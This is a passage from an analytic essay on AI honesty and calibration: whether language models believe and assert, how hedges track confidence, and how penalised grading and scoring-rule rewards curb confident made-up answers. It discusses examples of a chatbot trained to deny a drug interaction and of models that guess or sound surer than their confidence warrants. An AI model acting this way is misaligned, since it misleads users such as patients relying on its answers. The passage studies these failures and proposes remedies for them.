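
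*a* / (*a* + *d*).

If *a* is 0.72 and *d* is 0.18 for Farid's question, the credence is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. The formula leaves out the other 0.10, which covers replies that neither assent nor dissent, such as "Ask a pharmacist".

The formula also ignores hedges. Keeling and Street object that "probably" and "unlikely" also express attitudes to the claim. The objection is strong. If a model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.05, "No" 0.01 and "Unlikely" 0.90, the formula would yield a credence of 83%, although the model would nearly always answer that an interaction was unlikely.

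However, Hofweber and colleagues have a good reason for not using a model's hedges to determine its credence. They want to ask whether the hedges fit the credence, and if "probably" helped determine the credence, they would partly be comparing the word with itself.

A more serious limit for honesty, which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, is that the formula covers only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that can lie. Suppose a drug company trains a chatbot to deny the interaction, and it gives "No" a probability of 99%. The formula then sets the model's credence in the interaction at 1%, so its "No" counts as sincere, whatever other information the network contains.

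A classifier might catch such a lie because it uses the model's activations, not its answer. But its success shows only that the activations carry information about what is true. Keeling and Street point out that it could succeed by detecting desires, if the model's desires happened to match the truth. An internal signal that guides behaviour would be stronger evidence. If lowering the signal made a model decline more questions, the signal would be doing part of what confidence does in a person. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models do use confidence in this way.

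### When a model could have beliefs

A reader can learn the capital of France from a dictionary, but the dictionary doesn't believe anything. Hofweber and colleagues think that a language model could be in the same position even if its internal states represent the world:

1. A state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.
2. In a model trained only to predict text, a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.
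3. So a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs.

Belief, unlike imagination, is supposed to be true. There is nothing wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one isn't, but there is something wrong with believing it. Like something imagined, a false representation in a language model would still serve its purpose if it helped the model predict what people write.

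Developers train chatbots further by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truth, being true becomes part of the purpose of the model's states, and those states can be beliefs. Giving the model a camera, or training it on text chosen for accuracy, might have the same effect.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of training. DeVilling argues that raters prefer fluent and confident answers, so the training rewards a model for satisfying people and leaves it indifferent to truth. By Hofweber's own test, who is right depends on what the raters reward. The reward is tied to the truth if a rater looks up Farid's drugs in a database, but not if the rater just picks the answer that sounds more knowledgeable. A model could therefore have beliefs about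 subjects its raters checked carefully and lack them about others.

Hofweber and colleagues add that if a model does aim at truth, its credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Suppose it gives 0.7 to "The drugs interact" and 0.5 to "The drugs don't interact". Its combined Brier penalty is 0.34 if they interact and 0.74 if they don't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce those penalties to 0.32 and 0.72. Incoherent figures don't prove that a model has no credences, since people are incoherent too, but they give a developer one more reason to doubt that the model has a definite credence for "I'm 70% sure" to match.

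### Whether a model can assert anything

Even a model with beliefs might not be able to assert them. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program that rates a loan applicant, Lucie, as high risk, and ask what would make this rating a claim about her that the program is committed to. They list theories that define assertions by their norms, effects, causes or commitments. They leave it to others to research whether a machine can follow the proposed norms, but predict that existing theories will turn out to be modelled too closely on humans and will need adapting.

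Marcus and Schwenkler's honest speaker had to follow the rule "assert only what you believe". A system could conform to that rule by accident, so showing that a model's outputs conform to it would not show that the model follows it. Theories based on commitment may be easier to apply. Cappelen and Dever quote one on which anyone who asserts something is committed to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. DeVilling reports a chatbot that gave the exact time in Tokyo and then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no live data. The apology looks like honouring a commitment only if the chatbot would also have stood by a true claim when a user wrongly objected.

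According to *AI assertion*, an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and it can be sanctioned by the agents it deals with. Models without further training fail the first condition, much as they fail Hofweber's test for belief. Farid can stop trusting a chatbot that misinforms him, but this isn't obviously a sanction if nothing changes for the chatbot.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models can't assert at all:

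1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to weigh her listener's goals in the conversation properly and act accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of assertion do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
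6. So present language models can't assert.

Liars are no counterexample, because a liar can cooperate but chooses not to. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Almotahari supports it by arguing that we owe respect to anyone who respects us in a shared activity, that we owe language models none, and that they therefore don't respect us. Someone who thinks that a chatbot really does weigh Farid's goals could reason in the other direction and conclude that he owes it something.

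Defenders of AI assertion point to airport announcements. Passengers learn the gate from a loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer is speaking, so it seems arbitrary to call only the employee's announcement an assertion. Almotahari replies that if the computer's announcement works without cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way, perhaps as a reliable clock does.

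If Almotahari is right, a chatbot that answers "Yes" at 80% confidence is like a clock in that it can be wrong but not dishonest. Farid could still be misled, and the people who made the chatbot sound surer than its record justified could still be dishonest. DeVilling also denies that models have beliefs or intentions, but judges their outputs as claims to knowledge because users rely on them that way.

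### Calibrated numbers and misleading words

DeVilling imagines a model answering trivia questions. On 50 of them it is 70% confident, and it gets exactly 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. But every reply has the form "The answer is X". The argument is roughly this:

1. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.
2. Users see the model's words and not its confidence.
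3. A model can use the same flat words whatever its confidence.
4. So a perfectly calibrated model can mislead its users.

This is correct, and it holds for people too, since Ana could be perfectly calibrated and still say "It's definitely open" every time. How badly users are misled depends on what they know about the model. Suppose there are another 50 questions on which it is 90% confident and gets 45 right. A user who treats all hundred answers as certain has an average Brier penalty of 0.20. A user who knows that the model is right 80% of the time, and so is 80% confident in every answer, has a penalty of 0.16. Giving the right percentage with each answer would lower the penalty only to 0.15. A general warning would provide most of the improvement that the percentages could, but it wouldn't tell users which answers to check, which matters much more for questions about drugs than for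 trivia.

DeVilling also claims that training on human ratings causes models to be well calibrated internally but overconfident in their wording. The paper has no data of its own on this, and the results of Terranova and colleagues support it only in part. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence models expressed in words. But training models to follow instructions worsened the calibration of their token probabilities and improved that of their expressed confidence. The test is imperfect because the researchers asked for hedges and percentages, whereas DeVilling's complaint is about what models say when nobody asks how confident they are.

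"Liar" is too strong a word for the trivia model, which isn't lying by Marsili's condition because it asserts things that are more likely true than false. For the detailed diagnosis, DeVilling prefers Frankfurt's notion of bullshit. On that account, the model is like the candidate who believed that the drought would end but would have told the farmers so anyway, because its confidence tracks the truth but doesn't affect its wording.

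The proposed remedy is to answer flatly above 90% confidence, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and put the doubt first below 60%. A developer would still have to decide which measure of confidence to use. With the invented readings for Farid's question, the model could answer with a flat "Yes" if the developer used the stated percentage, but would have to add a qualification if the developer used the classifier or the token probability.

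### Moore's paradox in language models

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Moore's sentences to test whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off.

The models read that a character called Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and judged whether the statement made sense. Across 200 such statements, they generally accepted Moore's sentences less often than harmless ones ending "but that's okay" and more often than contradictions ending "but it isn't". People rank the three kinds in the same order. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

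In another version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and added her own comment. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence. The models evidently responded to whether Robin was asserting the words or only reading them aloud.

Zheng and colleagues then described twelve situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. For each one, the models rated how likely she was to assert something, deny it, say she didn't know, or say Moore's sentence. The researchers compared these ratings with what imaginary speakers who followed different norms would say. Ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models fitted a speaker who asserts only what she believes better than one who asserts only what her evidence justifies. With reasoning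 on, the K2 models' ratings fitted both equally well.

The two norms give different results when belief goes against evidence. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but believes it is unsafe because it looks dangerous. In cases like this, nearly all the models treated "It isn't safe" as acceptable for her to say. Most people in Kneer's experiments, by contrast, disapproved of a man who stated a flight's gate on a hunch.

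This contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the models rated how *likely* Robin was to say something, while Kneer asked what a speaker *should* say. The traveller with a hunch about the last bus was quite likely to share it, though he shouldn't have. The ratings may only be predictions that people say what they believe. The researchers also didn't compare the ratings with a knowledge or certainty norm.

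The models were inconsistent about Robin. When Zheng and colleagues asked which situations she might be in if she uttered Moore's sentence, the models often chose ones in which, by their own earlier ratings, she wouldn't say it. With reasoning on, they did this in 27% to 58% of those situations, depending on the model family. In their written reasoning, they often cited a rule about assertion or mentioned Moore by name. The researchers conclude that the models recognise such sentences as odd but don't work this out from what a speaker must believe, though they caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its judgement.

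All these questions were about Robin, so the answers don't show whether the models are sincere. A con artist understands that assertions convey belief, and depends on it. A model could judge every one of Robin's sentences correctly and still tell Farid something that it doesn't believe, if it believes anything. To test its sincerity, researchers would have to make the model the speaker and compare its assertions with its internal state. The result could depend on whether they measured that state with token probabilities, repeated answers, a stated percentage or a classifier.

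## Testing and training AI systems to assert with calibrated confidence

Developers can test how a model expresses confidence by scoring its replies to questions with known answers, without settling whether it has beliefs. The scoring method matters because developers train and choose models partly to raise their scores, and the most common method rewards guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

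In a *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of them said it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models:

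1. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
2. A guess has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0.
3. So a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is.
4. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods.
5. So development favours models that guess.

Right-or-wrong grading is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that test's grading guide could give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, fewer than the 5 or 6 it could give an answer with factual errors. They acknowledge that separate tests for made-up answers exist, but argue that these have little influence when the main tests all reward guessing.

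Guessing in an exam isn't dishonest if everyone knows that the rules encourage it, so the quiz contestant who said "1760" deceived nobody. But a model that has learned to guess in tests may also guess when Farid asks about his heart tablets, and he has no reason to think it is guessing.

Grading explains why made-up answers persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of facts like birthdays that a well-calibrated model gets wrong after this stage is at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear just once, it should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but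 right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to do so.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. For a model with confidence *c*, the expected score from answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*)*L*,

which is above 0 only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, a developer sets

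*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% confident that Farid's drugs interact, answering "Yes" has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty rises to 0.9/0.1 = 9 points and the expected score falls to 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should say "I don't know".

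Examiners have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that the model can adjust to the stakes. The penalty then determines a numerical threshold for how confident the model must be before it answers. This threshold is 0 under ordinary grading and would be 1 under a strict certainty standard, which requires an infinite penalty. A developer can choose any threshold in between, and can require more confidence for questions about insulin than for questions about chewing gum.

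The penalty can change which of two models scores higher. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, without mentioning any penalty. The last three rows of the table show the models' scores under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
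| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | **20.6** |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | **−4.8** | −56.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | **−46.4** | −209.8 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong more than three times as often. When the instructions set no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and got 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower score under ordinary grading was therefore due to greater caution rather than less knowledge.

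Kalai and colleagues also tried to reduce errors in four stronger models by having each model answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Without this check, all four models scored below 0 when the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Stating the threshold doesn't help a model that misjudges how likely it is to be right.

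A test with one threshold also reveals little about how confident a model is. At a threshold of 0.75, a model should answer without hedging whether it is 76% or 99% confident, and it gets no extra credit for saying "probably". A test can solve this by repeating each question at every threshold *t* from 0 to 1. Suppose abstaining earns *t* points and a wrong answer earns 0, which creates the same incentives. A model that answers up to a threshold *h* and abstains above it then misses out on (1 − *h*)²/2 points if its answer is right and *h*²/2 if it is wrong. That is half the Brier penalty for reporting a probability of *h*, so the model maximizes its expected score by switching at its true confidence.

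### How often current models say "I don't know"

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. According to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), this rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In June 2026 the rates were 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

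By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the test. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss also writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which would be misleading if the rate still excludes questions the model answers correctly.

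Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 4.2%, so that of the other 55 it answers about 2 wrongly and declines about 53. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 9, the model scores about 24. A model that gets the same number right but has a rate of 86% gives about 47 wrong answers and scores about −381. Low rates are therefore valuable when mistakes are heavily penalized. The best models seem to have improved quickly during 2026, though the comparison is inexact because the test changed.

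However, the rate doesn't measure calibration. It doesn't show whether a model is usually right when it says "probably", or how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

### What silence costs

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate how many right answers a model withholds when it declines to answer questions it is unsure about. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75% of questions right. If it withholds enough of its least confident answers to cut its wrong answers from 25% to 5% of questions, it also withholds 52% of its right ones. Out of 100 questions, it then answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines the other 59.

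The loss is so large because a calibrated model may still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, like the forecaster who said "30%" every morning and couldn't tell wet days from dry ones. Researchers measure this ability as the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Yona and colleagues used a value of 0.71 in their simulation, and most published results on realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its right answers.

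A model can hedge these answers instead of declining to give them. Among 100 answers that a calibrated model holds at 60% confidence, about 60 are right. Declining to give any of them would withhold those 60, while stating them all flatly would present about 40 errors as facts. "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" gives users the answer and warns them to check it. For this reason, Yona and colleagues propose counting only *confident* errors as hallucinations. Developers still shouldn't treat hedged errors as harmless, since a wrong answer about Farid's tablets could harm him even if it is hedged.

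A model that is unsure of an answer can also give a less specific one instead of declining to answer. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme ask a model the same question many times and group its answers by meaning. Suppose the model, asked for the largest American city, names Los Angeles most often but sometimes New York. Their program starts with the most common answer, adds similar ones and writes a claim that covers them all, such as "a coastal city". They use questions with known answers to determine how broad the claims must be to keep errors below a chosen rate.

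This suits a speaker who wants to say only what she is nearly certain of. "It was around 2019 or 2020" is often a better answer than "2020" or "I don't know". But "a coastal city" is little help to someone who wants to know the largest city, and the broader claim hides the model's best guess. The method would help Farid even less, because no useful answer lies between a dangerous interaction and none.

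Models that can search the web may not have to choose between these options. Yona and colleagues argue that these models still need to detect their own uncertainty. Otherwise they may search for information they already have, fail to search when they should, or rely on a bad page instead of their own well-supported answer.

### Scoring how faithfully a model hedges

Hedging helps users only if the hedges match the model's confidence. Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could estimate whether their own answers were right. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, published the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to add phrases such as "90% confidence" to its answers to arithmetic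 questions. These phrases were well calibrated, and remained moderately so on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

Yona and colleagues measure faithful expression separately from accuracy. They take a model's confidence in a claim to be the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. They then ask how likely a reader would think the claim, judging only by the wording, and use another language model as the reader. For a response with several claims,

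faithfulness = 1 − average of |confidence conveyed − confidence held|.

Suppose a model warns Farid that two drugs interact, and 2 of its 10 repeated answers contradict the warning, so its confidence is 0.8. An answer's score is 1 minus the gap between the model's confidence and the confidence a reader takes the answer to convey. If "Yes" conveys 100%, it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If "Probably" conveys 75%, it scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The scores would be the same if the drugs turned out not to interact. The formula measures something like Bernard Williams's Sincerity but not Accuracy, so a model that repeats a misconception every time can state it without hedging and score 1.

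A model that is usually confident could score well by always sounding sure. Yona and colleagues therefore use a version of the score that gives equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain is then off by 0.5 on average, so it scores 0.5. They cite scores of about 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models, without measuring them again, and conclude that the models' words only weakly reflect their confidence.

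However, a model can score well even if its hedges tell users nothing. Yona and colleagues say that a model gets 0.5 if its wording doesn't depend on its confidence. By their formula, a model that always sounds certain does get 0.5, but one whose every answer sounds 50% likely gets 0.75, because its wording differs from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. That beats the leading models. Yona and colleagues warn that uniform hedging is uninformative, so testers should also check whether a model's wording gets firmer as its confidence rises.

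### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way. If a friend always says "perhaps" when she is nearly sure, people who know her can learn what she means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether users could learn what a model's hedges mean in the same way.

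They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when they were unsure. For each hedge on each dataset, they calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing it, again using repeated answers. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge on new questions. They also ranked the hedges from weakest to strongest on each dataset and compared the rankings. A score of 1 means the order was the same on every dataset, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The table shows results for four of the models.

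| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets | Ranking score | Ranking score without flat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 points | 21 points | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A user who learned what "I think" means in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers on one subject would be about twice as far off when interpreting it on another. Most of the ranking scores also fell sharply when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences with no hedge. So models often distinguish unhedged answers from hedged ones, but are much less consistent about which hedge is stronger.

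The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors of 8 and 12 points, perhaps partly because its hedges all went with similar levels of confidence. That similarity makes prediction easy but the choice of hedge uninformative, and the model's ranking score was only 0.32.

These results depend on using repeated answers to measure confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) avoided that problem by giving nine models estimates to put into words. Each model received 100 estimates of the probability of something such as a flood or a severe drug allergy, and chose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same estimates. But they sometimes chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability, and they did even worse at describing how uncertain the estimates were. Giving them a precise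 summary of the estimates didn't solve the problem.

It seems, then, that models can have trouble choosing the right words for their confidence even when they have a percentage. Most of the nine models tested were small, though they included GPT-5.4. For Farid, a model that gives its percentage alongside the word "probably" would reduce the risk.

### Users who misread or ignore hedges

Even a hedge that accurately reflects an AI system's confidence can mislead if readers take it to mean a different probability. Terranova and colleagues asked 7 to 10 native speakers of each of seven languages to read answers containing 80 expressions of confidence and give the lowest and highest probability that each might convey. The ranges were wide, averaging 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more confident than English, German and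 French speakers did, while Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident than most other groups did.

A company that adjusts its chatbot's hedges for English readers therefore can't assume that direct translations will work. The differences may not all be due to the readers, though, because a language model wrote the expressions separately in each language, and some may have been stronger than their counterparts. The models in the study were also generally better calibrated in English than in the other languages, so speakers of those languages may get both less calibrated answers and hedges that translate poorly.

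Some users ignore hedges. Liu and Cohan cite studies in which hedges helped people judge when to believe a model, but Terranova and colleagues cite others suggesting that people may still overestimate its confidence. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from people who disregard warnings.

Whether to hedge or abstain depends partly on how many people take notice. Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer. Acting on a right answer is worth 1 to a user, and acting on a wrong one costs 3. A user who ignores the hedge can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Suppose a user who notices it checks the answer first and gains 0.5 on average after allowing for the trouble, while "I don't know" is worth 0. If a share *s* of users notice the hedge, giving the answer is better than abstaining when

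0.5*s* − 0.6(1 − *s*) > 0,

which means that *s* must be above about 55%. Developers could find out by testing whether hedges change what users do, instead of only asking whether they like them.

A commercial objection is that people prefer confident answers, so a company that trains its chatbot to hedge may lose customers. Yona and colleagues reply that hedges needn't be intrusive. In a long answer, the model can flag only the doubtful date or line of code, provided it can identify which details are doubtful.

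### Training a model to report its confidence

A developer can train a model to state its confidence by making its reward depend on a scoring rule. One version works like this:

1. The developer collects questions with known answers.
2. The model answers each question several times and adds a percentage, *q*, to each answer.
3. A grading program sets *y* to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
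4. The program gives a reward of *y* − (*q* − *y*)², which is a point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty.
5. A training program adjusts the model to make responses with higher rewards more likely, and the process repeats.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

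The score must include a point for a right answer, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, report 0% confidence and lose nothing. Kalai and colleagues make a similar criticism of tests that measure only calibration error, which a model could pass perfectly by always being wrong and always reporting 0% confidence.

If a written training example says "I don't know" in reply to a question the model can answer, it teaches the model to express doubts it doesn't have. Even an example that is right at first may become wrong, because later training may teach the model the answer. A reward based on the model's latest answers stays up to date during training, though the model's knowledge could still change afterwards.

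Developers can also correct a model's wording without retraining it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use other language models to estimate how confident an answer sounds. A formula fitted to earlier right and wrong answers converts this estimate into a more realistic probability. Their system then looks up hedges that convey about that probability, and a language model rewrites the answer with one of them. If answers that sound 95% certain have been right only 80% of the time, "It's X" might become "It's probably X".

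Yeh and colleagues tested this on five models and three sets of questions, and it reduced calibration error by up to 58%. They also report improvements of up to 66% in "faithfulness", by which they mean how well the words fit the truth, not the model's own confidence. The method can make a system more reliable without making the model's words express its confidence, much like the program that replaced every "95%" with "80%". The method can also start from the model's token probabilities or repeated answers, which should bring the hedges closer to the model's confidence.

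### Hedges learned by imitation

A model could learn to express doubt when people expect it rather than when its own answer is uncertain. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its hedging would seem appropriate in most tests, because models are usually less accurate about obscure things. But it would also hedge about an obscure village that its training text described in detail, and state a famous person's middle name without hedging when the answer was only a guess.

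Even with a scoring-rule reward, a model that answers about 80% of drug questions correctly can get a fair reward by stating 80% confidence every time. It would get a higher reward by distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't, but it may not learn how. The GPT-3 experiment gives some reason for optimism, since Lin and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence responded to uncertainty in its own answers and wasn't just copied from examples.

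One test is whether a second model, given the same questions, can predict the first model's errors as well as the first model can. If so, the first model may be relying on features of the questions that anyone could notice. A more direct test is to ask a model about an obscure fact, teach it the fact, and then ask again in the same words. If the model now answers correctly every time but still says "I'm not sure", it is probably hedging because of the topic rather than its own confidence.
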